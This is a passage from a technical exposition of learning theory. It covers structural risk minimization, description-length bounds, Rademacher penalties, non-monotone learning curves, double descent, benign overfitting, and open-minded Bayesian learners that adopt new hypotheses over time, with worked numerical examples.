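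Not knowing the right class in advance adds little to the number of examples SRM needs or to its error, because both additions depend on the logarithm of the class's position in the list. For a list in which class j has VC dimension j, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calculate that SRM needs at most 8C·log(2j)/ε² more examples than a learner that knows the right class, where C is the constant in the VC bound. The number of examples needed to learn the class grows in proportion to j, so the extra examples make up a smaller share of the total as the classes get larger. Sutherland puts the added error at about √(log j/n) for losses between 0 and 1.

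These figures compare upper bounds, not actual risks. But Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* shows that SRM is also nearly optimal in the worst case. Suppose each class's VC dimension V_j is at most a constant times that of the class before it, and we know only an upper limit on each class's approximation error. Then every learning method has some distribution on which its excess risk is at least a constant times the best balance between approximation error and √(V_j/n). SRM achieves the same balance with √(V_j·log n/n) in place of √(V_j/n), so no method can improve on its worst case by more than a factor of a constant times √(log n).

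### What the bound leaves unknown

Because the oracle bound depends on the position of the best hypothesis, the learner cannot tell how far its chosen rule is from the best on the list.

Suppose there is no label noise and the correct labels alternate between 0 and 1 across 1,024 equal cells. The eleventh class contains a perfect rule, but every coarser cell is half 0s and half 1s, so every rule in the first ten classes has a risk of one half. After 1,000 examples, the best score is about 0.54, for a rule with one cell. The 1,024-cell class fits the sample perfectly, but its penalty is 0.60. At about 1,300 examples, the penalty is low enough that SRM switches to this class, and the risk drops from 0.5 to about 0.15. SRM would also give a best score of about 0.54 after 1,000 examples if the labels were coin flips, so a stable choice of class is not evidence that the learner has converged.

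### Consistency and the memorizing learner

In the original cell problem, none of the classes contains the Bayes rule, so the nonuniform guarantee compares SRM only with cell rules that approximate the Bayes rule. A theorem of Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi extends the comparison to the Bayes rule itself. *Complexity Regularization and Local Metric Entropy* (Latorre, 2014) states the theorem for SRM with penalty √(32·V_j·log(en)/n), where e is the base of natural logarithms. SRM with this penalty is strongly universally consistent if, for every distribution, the best risk in class j approaches the Bayes risk as j grows, and if the sum of e^(−V_j) over all classes is finite. The cell classes satisfy both conditions.

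Consistency alone is a much weaker property. Memorize, the learner that only looks up stored labels, is consistent whenever the possible inputs are countable. For any ε > 0, some finite set of inputs then carries all but at most ε of the probability. The chance that n examples miss a particular input of probability p is (1 − p)^n, which tends to zero, so the learner eventually has many copies of every input in that set. Its majority vote on each input then settles on the better label, if there is one. Since this holds for every ε, the risk tends to the Bayes risk.

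How long this takes depends on the distribution. Suppose the inputs are a million equally likely fractions between 0 and 1, every label is 1, and the default is 0. After 10,000 examples, the memorizing learner has seen about 1% of the inputs and errs on the other 99%. It needs about 4.6 million examples to reduce its error to 1%, and with a billion equally likely fractions it would need a thousand times as many. For any distribution over the fractions, SRM on the cell classes needs at most about 980 examples to bring its error within 0.1 of that of the rule that always outputs 1, with 95% confidence. The memorizing learner has no limit that holds for every distribution, even for this simple rule, so it is consistent but not a nonuniform learner.

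A nonuniform guarantee does not always mean that the error falls faster for a fixed distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* gives examples of classes that are not nonuniformly learnable, yet the error falls exponentially on every distribution that some member fits perfectly. But the error can fall arbitrarily slowly for some countable unions of classes with finite VC dimension.

### Description length

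SRM can also treat each hypothesis as a separate class. Such a class has no capacity to penalize, so the penalty depends only on the hypothesis's weight. One way to set the weights is to describe each hypothesis as a string of bits, in a language where no description is the beginning of another, and give a hypothesis whose description is |h| bits long the weight 2^(−|h|).

These weights sum to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. To see why, flip a coin repeatedly and write down the results until they spell out a description. A given description of |h| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|h|), and the probabilities of different descriptions cannot sum to more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis then satisfies

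R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((|h| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

Choosing the hypothesis with the smallest right-hand side is a form of the minimum description length principle. The hypotheses could be all the programs in some programming language, so in principle a learner can compete with any computable rule. In practice, the search is the obstacle. About 100,000 examples are enough to learn the class of programs up to 1,000 bits long to an accuracy of 0.1, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that an exhaustive search would have to check 2^1000 programs.

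With a suitable language, penalizing individual rules can work better than penalizing whole classes. Suppose the language has a short form for cell rules whose label changes only once across the interval. With 64 cells, such a rule needs 15 bits: one to mark the short form, seven for the number of cells, six for the position of the change and one for which side gets the label 1. An arbitrary 64-cell rule in the same language needs 72 bits. With 3,000 examples and the boundary at 1/3, the best single-change rule with 64 cells has a score of 0.160 and an excess risk of 0.004, compared with 0.172 and 0.017 for SRM's choice of 16 cells. The short form helps because the true rule changes label only once, and it would not have helped with the alternating labels.

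### Is the order of the classes arbitrary?

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that one language can assign 3 bits to one hypothesis and 100,000 to another, while a different language does the reverse. Both languages give valid bounds, but the bounds favour opposite hypotheses. They conclude that short descriptions have no inherent advantage. The guarantee depends on the designer committing to a language, or to a list of classes and weights, before seeing the sample. This rules out finding a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly and then putting it in its own class at the top of the list.

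In a deeper criticism, the philosopher John Norton argues that a preference for simplicity succeeds only when background facts about the subject happen to match the chosen notion of simplicity. On this view, SRM relies on an unstated assumption that the truth is simple. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues provided some support for this in 2022 by comparing ERM on the union of a simple and a complex class with SRM on the two classes in order. SRM had the better bound when the correct hypothesis was in the simple class, and ERM did when it was in the complex class.

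Sterkenburg replies that SRM is a strategy and not a claim about the world. ERM gives no finite-sample guarantee over a set of infinite VC dimension. To get one, a learner has to divide the set into classes and trade fit against capacity, whether or not the truth is simple. This is a good argument for having some order, but not for any particular one. Under the bound, a class's place in the list matters little. If the 64-cell class were in millionth place instead of seventh, it would need only about 45% more examples for the same penalty. The choice of what goes into each class can matter much more. If every class contained only cell rules for the left half of the interval, no order would make up for the missing rules.

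### Penalties computed from the data

A more practical objection is that SRM's penalties must hold for the worst distribution, so they are often too large for the actual one. With 30,000 examples in the cell problem, SRM chooses 32 cells and has an excess risk of about 0.008. With 1,024 cells, each cell would still hold about 29 examples, enough to make its majority label almost certainly correct, and the excess risk would be about 0.0003. Sutherland observes that when a method minimizes a bound, its performance depends on how well people can prove bounds.

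Koltchinskii replaces the VC penalty with one computed from the sample. Each example i receives a random sign r_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher penalty is based on the largest absolute value, over all rules h in the class, of

(1/n) · Σ r_i · (1 if h mislabels example i, otherwise 0).

Finding this maximum is equivalent to running ERM on a randomly relabelled sample. A class that can fit random labels well gets a large penalty, because its good fit to the real labels is weak evidence that it will predict new data well. The full penalty is twice this maximum plus a term of order 1/√n that controls the probability of failure.

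For 32 cells and 30,000 examples, the full penalty is about 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the VC penalty in the consistency theorem. The penalty from counting the rules is only 0.02, so random relabelling has no advantage here. It helps when the data use only part of a class's capacity. Suppose all inputs fell in the first hundredth of the interval and the rules had 4,096 cells. Only about 41 cells would contain examples, and the Rademacher penalty would be about 0.10. Counting all 2^4096 rules would give 0.22, because the count doesn't depend on where the inputs are. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, derive similar data-dependent bounds for decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines.

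Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi prove in *Model Selection and Error Estimation* that any good estimate of a rule's risk can serve the same purpose. For the simplest estimate, the learner sets aside m examples, runs ERM in each class on the rest, and measures each resulting rule's error on the m examples. It then minimizes that error plus √(ln j/m). If it sets aside 10,000 of the 30,000 examples in the cell problem, the scores for 256, 512 and 1,024 cells differ by less than 0.0002, and all three are lower than the score for 32 cells. The excess risk would be about 0.001 or less. This works so well here because only one rule from each class is compared, so the penalty no longer has to cover the worst rule in the class. The disadvantage is that a third of the data cannot be used to fit the rules.

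The sample can also determine the classes themselves. Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett, Williamson and Anthony introduced SRM over data-dependent hierarchies in the 1990s. In their main example, the order depends on the margin, the distance between a classifier's boundary and the nearest examples, which is unknown before seeing the data. The bound still holds because the procedure for ordering the hypotheses is fixed in advance and a large margin on one sample makes a large margin on a second sample likely. In *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (2002), Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues define a complexity measure for classes built from the sample and prove that a version of SRM over hierarchies of these classes is consistent.

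Koltchinskii goes further and lets the search build the hierarchy. At each stage, the learner computes the Rademacher penalty over the finite pool of rules that its search has produced so far. He suggests that this may explain the success of boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into a complicated one that often predicts well despite its high capacity. The search may examine only a small part of the full class, in which case a penalty based on the whole class would be far too large.

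## Why performance can get worse as data and capacity grow

A consistent learner approaches the Bayes risk in the limit, but its risk can rise along the way. Devroye and colleagues asked in 1996 whether a universally consistent learner could avoid such setbacks, and conjectured that none could. A learner is monotone if, for every distribution and every sample size n, one more example never increases its expected risk:

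E[risk after n + 1 examples] ≤ E[risk after n examples].

The expectation averages over all the samples the learner might receive, so a monotone learner can still get worse after a misleading example, as long as more data don't make it worse on average.

### Setbacks from splitting cells

Majority voting over a fixed set of cells is monotone because each cell's vote becomes more reliable as examples arrive. Memorize is monotone for the same reason. But a cell rule has to split its cells to be consistent on [0,1], and *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2021) shows that a split can raise the error even if the sample grows at the same time.

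Suppose that each label in the left half of the interval is 1 with probability 0.4, and every label in the right half is 0. Predicting 0 everywhere is optimal and gives the Bayes risk of 0.2. With 11 examples and a single cell, the 1s form a majority only 1.2% of the time, so the expected risk is 0.207. Now suppose the learner has 22 examples, 11 in each half, and splits the interval in two. The 1s form a majority in the left cell 25% of the time, and the expected risk rises to 0.225, because the 0s from the right half no longer help outvote the 1s from the left. The learner needs more than 100 examples to get back to 0.207. SRM's penalty makes splitting too early less likely but doesn't rule it out.

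Expected loss can rise with more data even when the hypothesis class does not grow. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) shows this for a class with one adjustable number, the slope h of a line y = hx, fitted by ERM with squared loss. In one of the paper's distributions, nearly every example is x = 0.1, y = 1, but one in 100,000 is x = 1, y = 1. A sample without the rare example gives a slope of 10, which is almost the best possible. One rare example in a sample of 100 lowers the slope to about 5.5, which makes predictions for the common examples much worse. Larger samples are more likely to include a rare example, and at first they contain too few common examples to offset it. The expected loss therefore rises by about 24% between 1 and 100 examples before it falls again.

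Loog and colleagues prove that for squared, absolute and hinge loss, for any sample size, there is a distribution on which one more training example makes linear ERM perform worse. This is consistent with the PAC bounds, because they set an upper limit on excess risk that shrinks as the sample grows but don't require the risk itself to fall with each added example.

### When the class contains the truth

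Maximum likelihood can also get worse as data are added, at any sample size, even when it only estimates the variance of a normal distribution with a known mean. Loog and colleagues proved this for data that do not come from a normal distribution, so the model is incorrect. In *Open Problem*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) asked how far learners are monotone in general, including whether a correct model would restore monotonicity.

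*On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) shows that the maximum likelihood estimator's expected excess log loss falls with every added observation when the data are normal, in any number of dimensions, with an unknown covariance and a known or unknown mean. Each observation also helps less than the one before. GPT-5.2 Pro and an unreleased variant of it found all the proofs, and Sellke and Yin supplied the prompts and checked the results. The theorem gives little assurance for a learner with a growing class, though, because a sieve usually does not contain the true distribution at any finite stage.

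Performance can also worsen on real data as the training set grows. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of measured learning curves, 11.1% of curves are significantly non-monotone. A few learners, including support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel, produce most of these curves. Methods based on decision trees and methods that combine many predictors produce the fewest.

### Making any classifier monotone

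Pestov disproved the 1996 conjecture with a cell rule that is both universally consistent and monotone. The rule keeps its current predictions until it has collected a large new batch of data, and it splits only cells in which a separate test sample contains a good mixture of labels. It leaves nearly pure cells whole because their few exceptions may all lie in one small part, where a separate vote would be uncertain. The rule relaxes the requirement for mixed labels as the data accumulate.

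*Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert any classification algorithm into a monotone one. The method trains the algorithm on a first portion of the sample, then on a larger portion, and compares the two resulting rules on fresh examples. It replaces the old rule only if the new one does better.

This validation test is not enough by itself, because if the new rule is worse, any chance of choosing it raises the expected risk. Bousquet and colleagues solve this by flipping some of the predictions at random, and flipping fewer as the sample grows. The improvement from less flipping outweighs the harm from occasional bad replacements. Flipping would help a rule that is wrong more than half the time, so with two labels the method first takes the better of each rule and its opposite.

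For every distribution, the converted learner's expected risk with m examples is at most the original learner's at some sample size between about m/30 and m, plus a term of order √(log m/m). Converting SRM therefore gives a learner whose expected risk never rises as the sample grows and which still competes with every rule on the list, although it may need about 30 times as much data. The theorem covers only classification error, and risk can still rise in a particular run.

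### Double descent

Performance worsens much more when a learner has about as many parameters as examples. This happens in linear regression, where the outcome is a weighted sum of features plus noise of variance σ². Least squares has one best fit when there are fewer features than examples. When there are more, infinitely many choices of weights fit the sample perfectly, and people usually choose the weights whose squares have the smallest sum, called the minimum-norm solution.

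Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculate the expected error exactly for independent standard normal features (isotropic Gaussian inputs). Let p be the number of features in use and β the vector of true weights, and suppose all the relevant features are in use. The excess risk is then

σ²·p/(n − p − 1) if p ≤ n − 2,

σ²·n/(p − n − 1) + ‖β‖²·(1 − n/p) if p ≥ n + 2,

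and it is infinite in between. The terms with σ² are variance, caused by fitting noise. The other term is bias, because n examples reveal the true weights in only n of the p directions and the minimum-norm solution sets the rest to zero. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Features (p) | Variance | Share of ‖β‖² lost to bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 |
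| 99 to 101 | infinite | at most 1% |
| 150 | 2.04 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

The peak comes from fitting every example exactly. To match the noise in one example without disturbing the fit to the others, a learner with p features and n examples can use only the part of that example's input that is not a combination of the other inputs. This part lies in a space of p − n + 1 dimensions. When p is close to n, it is often tiny, so the weights must be very large to produce the required change. Adding features enlarges this part, so smaller weights are enough. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) describes the minimum-norm fit as becoming more regularized as p grows.

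If increasing p also adds relevant features that were missing, the total risk can fall, rise to the peak and fall again, hence the name double descent. The peak can occur without noise. Belkin and colleagues find it in a noise-free model built from Fourier series, and *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) analyzes such models further.

Whether a growing class meets the peak depends on its schedule. The table gives the variance alone, again with σ² = 1.

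| Schedule for p | n = 36 | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| n/2 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 100 throughout | 0.57 | infinite | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 10·√n | 1.57 | infinite | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| n^1.5/10 | 1.69 | infinite | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The √n schedule stays below the peak, and its variance vanishes. Growth at half the sample size also avoids the peak, but the variance never falls below 1. The schedule 10·√n satisfies the usual condition that capacity grow more slowly than n, yet it starts with more features than examples and crosses the peak at n = 100. A fixed class of 100 features crosses the peak at the same point, so more data make the fit worse as n approaches 100, even though capacity doesn't grow. The last schedule crosses the peak in the other direction, from fewer features than examples to more. Its variance also vanishes eventually,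 but its bias approaches ‖β‖², so it ends up doing no better than always predicting zero.

### Is it better to go past the peak?

Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, fit polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine wave. Test error is lowest around degree 5, peaks around degree 20 and falls again beyond degree 30. They suggest that one can use far too many parameters instead of searching for the right degree. But their comparison shows only that test error is lower at degree 50 than at the degree 20 peak, not that it is lower than at degree 5.

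In one case studied by Belkin and colleagues, there are 100 relevant features, 40 training examples, a total squared weight of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If the learner adds features in random order, using all 100 gives a risk of 0.67, which is lower than the risk with any number of features up to 40. If it adds the most important features first, and the squared weights fall like 1/j², the risk is about 0.12 with 14 features and still 0.67 with all 100. There is therefore good reason to keep a sieve or an SRM hierarchy with a sensible order below the peak, while a learner without information about which features matter may do better beyond it.

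The learner can also remove the peak instead of avoiding it. Belkin and colleagues report that the right amount of weight decay removes the double-descent shape from the risk curve. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) calls increasing p step by step a form of structural risk minimization (SRM), but without a penalty, this procedure lacks the part of SRM that guards against the peak.

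### Benign overfitting

Sieve capacity conditions and SRM penalties both stop a learner from reproducing noise. The main objection to them is that some learners fit noisy data perfectly and are still consistent (benign overfitting).

A perfect fit need not do harm. In the cell example with the boundary at 1/3, suppose the Bayes rule is changed only at the sampled inputs, to match their recorded labels. The new rule has zero empirical risk, but its risk is still 0.1 because a new input almost never coincides with an old one. Capacity conditions protect the learner whichever minimizer ERM returns, while benign overfitting depends on how the learner chooses among the perfect fits.

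One successful method is a vote that weights each example by 1/distance^b, where distance is measured from the input being classified. An example's weight becomes infinite at its own input, so the rule reproduces every recorded label. Luc Devroye and others proved in 1998 that the rule is consistent if b equals the number of input dimensions d. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) analyzes other values of b.

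The i-th nearest example has a weight of roughly i^(−b/d). If b = d, the weights fall like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The nearest example's share of the vote therefore tends to zero, but slowly, and is still about 7% with a million examples. If b = 2d, the nearest example has 61% of the weight however large the sample is, so a wrong label on that example decides the vote. If b = d/2, the nearest 1% of examples have only about 10% of the weight, so distant examples mask the local pattern.

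Barzilai and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered when b > d, meaning that the extra error does not vanish but is small when there is little label noise. When b < d, overfitting is catastrophic, so for some target the error stays above a constant even with hardly any noise. Benign overfitting requires both b = d and inputs that have a density in all d dimensions. If the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, b = d is too large and the overfitting is no longer benign.

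### The conditions on the data

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) characterizes the linear regression problems in which the minimum-norm fit predicts almost optimally. For this to happen, the number of directions that are unimportant for prediction must be much larger than the sample size.

Suppose one feature of variance 1 determines the outcome with a weight of 1, the noise variance is also 1, and there are 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.001. With 100 examples, the minimum-norm solution fits the noise by giving each irrelevant feature a small weight, so together these features add only about 0.01 to the risk. They also shrink the weight of the relevant feature by about 9%, and the total excess risk is about 0.03. If the irrelevant features had variance 1, the formula for isotropic inputs would give an excess risk of 1.0, the same as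 for always predicting zero. Any bound based on VC dimension is the same in both cases, because the class, the sample size and the noise are identical. Polson and Sokolov similarly object that such measures do not account for the preference for small weights.

The example works because the sample size n is much smaller than the number N of irrelevant features, which dilutes the noise, and much larger than N times their variance, which keeps the relevant weight nearly intact. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) derives a similar range of sample sizes for solutions that minimize other norms. A learner that relies on benign overfitting must therefore increase N faster than n, the opposite of a sieve's schedule. The variance of the added features must also shrink fast enough, but that depends on the data, which the learner does not control.

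Benign overfitting often fails when these conditions do not hold. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) shows that the minimum-norm linear fit generally converges to the wrong solution if the true relationship is not linear, although the results for classification are much more favourable. The survey *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that kernel interpolation, which fits the data exactly with the smallest-norm function in a chosen family, is inconsistent in several settings with a fixed number of inputs. The exception it mentions uses kernels with added spikes, which work like the altered Bayes rule above.

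*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a proof that two-layer neural networks overfit benignly on a simple task with flipped labels if the number of input dimensions is at least of order n²·log n, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is about 7 million dimensions, ignoring constants. With one input dimension, the overfitting is only tempered. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), which introduced the three categories, finds that deep networks used in practice also show tempered overfitting. So a large network can predict well after fitting its training data perfectly, but this is not evidence that it is consistent. Capacity conditions are not necessary for consistency, but replacing them requires knowing more about the data.

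### Moving to the richer model too late

A learner can also lose accuracy by growing too cautiously. Bayesian model averaging averages the predictions of several models, weighting each model in proportion to its prior probability times the probability it gave to all the data so far. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) identify a weakness of this method that they call the catch-up phenomenon.

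In one experiment, two nested models predict *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The simpler model uses only the previous character, and the richer one uses the previous two. The loss, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the character that comes next. The simpler model has fewer probabilities to learn, so it predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The richer model predicts better from then on, but its total loss stays higher until about character 310,000. Bayesian averaging weights the models by their accumulated loss, so it relies on the simpler model until that point. Over those 210,000 characters, it loses about 0.19 bits more per character than the richer model.

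As guaranteed, the average stays within a constant of the best single model. But that is a poor standard when the best model changes with the sample size, as it usually does in a nested sequence. Van Erven and colleagues therefore put the prior on sequences of models, such as "use the simpler model up to character 100,000, then the richer one", and average over these sequences to get what they call the switch distribution. If the prior gives a switch at time t the probability 1/(t(t + 1)), a switch at 100,000 adds only about 33 bits and could save 40,000. With k models, the computation takes time proportional to n·k.

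The switch distribution also addresses a conflict between two standard criteria for choosing a model. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) eventually selects the smallest model that contains the truth, but when no model contains it, predictions can converge more slowly than the best rate by a factor of order log n. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) often achieves the best rate but may keep selecting models that are too large. Van Erven and colleagues prove that switching is consistent under broad conditions and achieves the best rate in several problems, including density estimation with histograms. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) says that switching almost resolves the conflict, because when comparing two nested models it can still fall short of the best rate by a factor of order log log n. At a million observations, log log n is about 2.6 and log n is about 14.

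## Bayesian learners that add new hypotheses along the way

The switch distribution averages over a list of models fixed before the data arrive, and a standard Bayesian learner also needs such a list. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over sequences of outcomes, and its likelihood is the probability it gives to the data so far. As in Bayesian model averaging, its updated (posterior) probability is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. A hypothesis left off the list has a prior of 0, so its posterior stays at 0 however well it fits the data.

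A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that if the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner's probabilities for all future events converge to the true ones with probability one. Statisticians call this merging with the truth. If the true hypothesis is missing, the predictions may stay wrong forever.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that a learner cannot list every hypothesis at the start, even in theory, though doing so would solve the problem. For any method of prediction, there is a sequence in which the next outcome is always the one to which the method assigns the lower probability.

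### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony, who credited the idea to Putnam, suggested that Bayesian learners work with a limited set of "seriously proposed" hypotheses and enlarge it as people propose more. A catch-all hypothesis covers everything that nobody has formulated yet. Shimony thought it made no sense to give the catch-all a numerical probability, because it makes no definite predictions.

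Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn this idea into update rules, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. She starts with two hypotheses, that the kitchen is clean and each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, or that it is unclean and the chance is 20%. All five tests are positive. The likelihood of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a clean kitchen and 0.00032 for an unclean one, so if the priors were equal, she should think an unclean kitchen over three million times more probable. But five positive tests were unlikely even in an unclean kitchen, and she thinks of a new hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated, which gives the result a likelihood of 1.

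Wenmackers and Romeijn offer three ways to bring in the new hypothesis:

- The vocal version gives the catch-all a symbolic prior τ and a symbolic likelihood x, and carries both through every calculation. The new hypothesis takes part of τ as its prior. The learner can still compare two explicit hypotheses, because the unknown terms cancel, but it cannot put a number on either one's probability.
- The silent version never mentions the catch-all. All probabilities are conditional on the truth being in the current set. The learner gives the new hypothesis any posterior p it likes and multiplies the posteriors of the old hypotheses by 1 − p.
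- The hybrid version is silent between discoveries. When a new hypothesis arrives, the learner takes a prior for it from the catch-all, as if it had been there from the start, and calculates its posterior from all the data so far.

Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer the hybrid version because the silent version leaves it unclear whether old evidence affects the new hypothesis. With equal priors, the hybrid version makes contaminated strips 3,125 times more probable than an unclean kitchen, so the inspector can stop ordering dishes.

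### Losing the truth after finding it

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, ask whether such a learner still merges with the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. It does if only finitely many hypotheses arrive afterwards, because the learner is an ordinary Bayesian once the last one has arrived. But the learner cannot know that the search is over, and false hypotheses may keep arriving forever.

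The silent version fails immediately. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the learner already has the correct hypothesis. If it keeps accepting new hypotheses that assign probability 1 to tails on the next toss, and gives each a posterior of 20%, its probability for tails keeps returning to at least 20%, twice the true value.

The hybrid version also fails, even though it draws all new priors from a limited reserve. Suppose the coin is fair, and the learner gives the fair-coin hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and reserves the other 1/2 for the catch-all. After each toss, a colleague proposes a deterministic hypothesis that reproduces every toss so far and predicts heads from then on. (If the last toss was heads, the previous proposal still fits, so the learner needs a new one only after tails.) A hypothesis proposed after t tosses gets a prior of 1/(2t(t + 1)), so the new priors never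 add up to more than the reserve.

The new hypothesis fits perfectly, so its likelihood is 1, while the fair coin's is 2^(−t). The odds in favour of the new hypothesis are therefore 2^t/(t(t + 1)). Just after a tail, which refutes all the earlier proposals, the learner's beliefs are as follows:

| Tosses (t) | Prior of new hypothesis | Likelihood of new hypothesis | Likelihood of fair coin | Posterior of new hypothesis | Learner's probability of heads |
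|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/32 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1/220 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1/840 | 1 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 |

The learner becomes almost certain of heads before every toss and is wrong half the time. Each tail rules out the learner's current favourite hypothesis, but the next hypothesis proposed fits that tail too. The learner's probability of heads never falls below 0.7, so it never converges to one half.

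Smaller priors do not solve the problem. If a hypothesis proposed after t tosses gets only 2^(−t) of the reserve, its prior exactly offsets its better fit, and the learner still gives heads a probability of 0.75 after every tail. If the priors shrink faster than that, the colleague can wait longer between proposals, because the fair coin's likelihood halves with every toss. Sterkenburg and de Heide use such waits in their proof, where the i-th new hypothesis gets 2^(−i) of the reserve and the proposals come further and further apart. If the reserve is 1/2 and all the older hypotheses treat the coin as fair, a wait of 13 tosses is enough for the tenth new hypothesis to reach a posterior above two thirds.

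New hypotheses end up with too much probability here, whereas the philosopher John Earman had worried that hypotheses taken from a shrinking catch-all would start with too little to compete.

### Why a positive prior is not enough

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to a learner whose predictions all come from one prior, fixed before the data. The hybrid learner rewrites its prior after seeing the data, so its earlier predictions did not come from the prior it now has. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, even though the fair coin keeps a prior of at least 1/2 throughout, which would be enough if the prior were fixed.

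One can judge the learner's actual predictions by multiplying together the probabilities it gave to each outcome just before that outcome occurred. If this product never falls below some fixed fraction of the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the same sequence, the learner has what game theorists call a grain of truth, and merging follows. No such fraction exists in the coin example. If 20 tosses alternate between tails and heads, the product is more than three billion times smaller than the fair coin's 2^(−20), and this ratio keeps growing with further tosses.

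The deterministic hypotheses receive so much posterior probability because the colleague chooses them after seeing the tosses. To include them from the start, a learner would have needed one for each of the 2^t possible records of t tosses, and each would have received a tiny share of the prior. The same kind of selection invalidates a uniform convergence bound when a learner adds a rule to its class because the rule fits the sample.

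### Starting new hypotheses level with the learner

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair, which they call forward-looking, changes one step of the hybrid rule using a device from the theory of prediction with expert advice.

The learner sets aside a fixed reserve of prior probability for the catch-all, say 1/2. When a new hypothesis arrives, the learner takes the hypothesis's prior from what remains of the reserve. It sets the hypothesis's likelihood on the old data to the product of the probabilities the learner itself gave to the past outcomes, however well the hypothesis fits them. The new hypothesis therefore starts as if it had predicted as well as the learner, and its posterior on arrival equals its prior. From the next outcome onwards, its probability rises or falls according to its own predictions.

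In the coin example, a hypothesis that arrives after ten tosses now starts with a posterior below 1% instead of 90%. Each further head doubles its odds relative to the fair coin, but the first tail eliminates it. Long runs of heads are too rare to make up for the shrinking priors, so the learner's probability of heads converges to one half.

The general proof keeps track of how much probability the old hypotheses lose. If a new hypothesis arrives with posterior p, the old ones keep a share 1 − p of the total. Let τ₀ be the reserve when the true hypothesis is already in the set, and τ₁, τ₂, … the reserve after each later arrival. The forward-looking rule gives

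1 − p_j = (1 − τ_(j−1)) / (1 − τ_j).

When these shares are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel, and the product after i arrivals is (1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ_i), which is at least 1 − τ₀. The true hypothesis therefore keeps a positive grain no matter how many others arrive. Under the hybrid rule, the shares can repeatedly be close to zero, so the product has no such lower bound.

For the fair coin with a reserve of 1/2, the learner gives every sequence at least half the probability that the fair coin gives it. So the learner's total loss, measured as in the *Dorian Gray* experiment, exceeds the fair coin's by at most one bit, even over infinitely many tosses.

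Sterkenburg and de Heide also prove convergence for a cruder rule that limits posteriors directly. The new hypotheses share a fixed total d of posterior probability, and none may receive more than c, where c is less than 1. The old hypotheses then keep a share of at least e^(−d/(1−c)). Sterkenburg and de Heide prefer the version with the adjusted likelihood because one can interpret its reserve as the catch-all's prior. The reserve plays a role similar to the limited wealth of new hypotheses in some agents that work through every computable hypothesis.

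### What converges

Once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the learner's probability for the next outcome converges to the true probability, with probability one. This recovers the guarantee known as weak merging. It holds for any procedure that determines which hypotheses arrive and what priors they get, even one that reacts to the data to mislead the learner. The guarantee does not cover whether or when anyone will propose the true hypothesis.

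For a standard Bayesian, merging covers predictions about the whole future. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the same is true of the forward-looking learner but do not prove it. A proof is difficult because the learner's current beliefs about distant events don't account for hypotheses it will adopt before then. The learner also may not identify the true hypothesis, because a false one may make the same predictions from some point on.

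Convergence with probability one still allows failure on a set of sequences with total probability zero, and which sequences these are can depend on the hypotheses and priors that arrive. This is true even of a standard Bayesian. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a list of hypotheses, including the fair coin, such that for any single sequence of tosses, some choice of positive priors makes the predictions fail on that sequence.

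### The cost of ignoring old evidence

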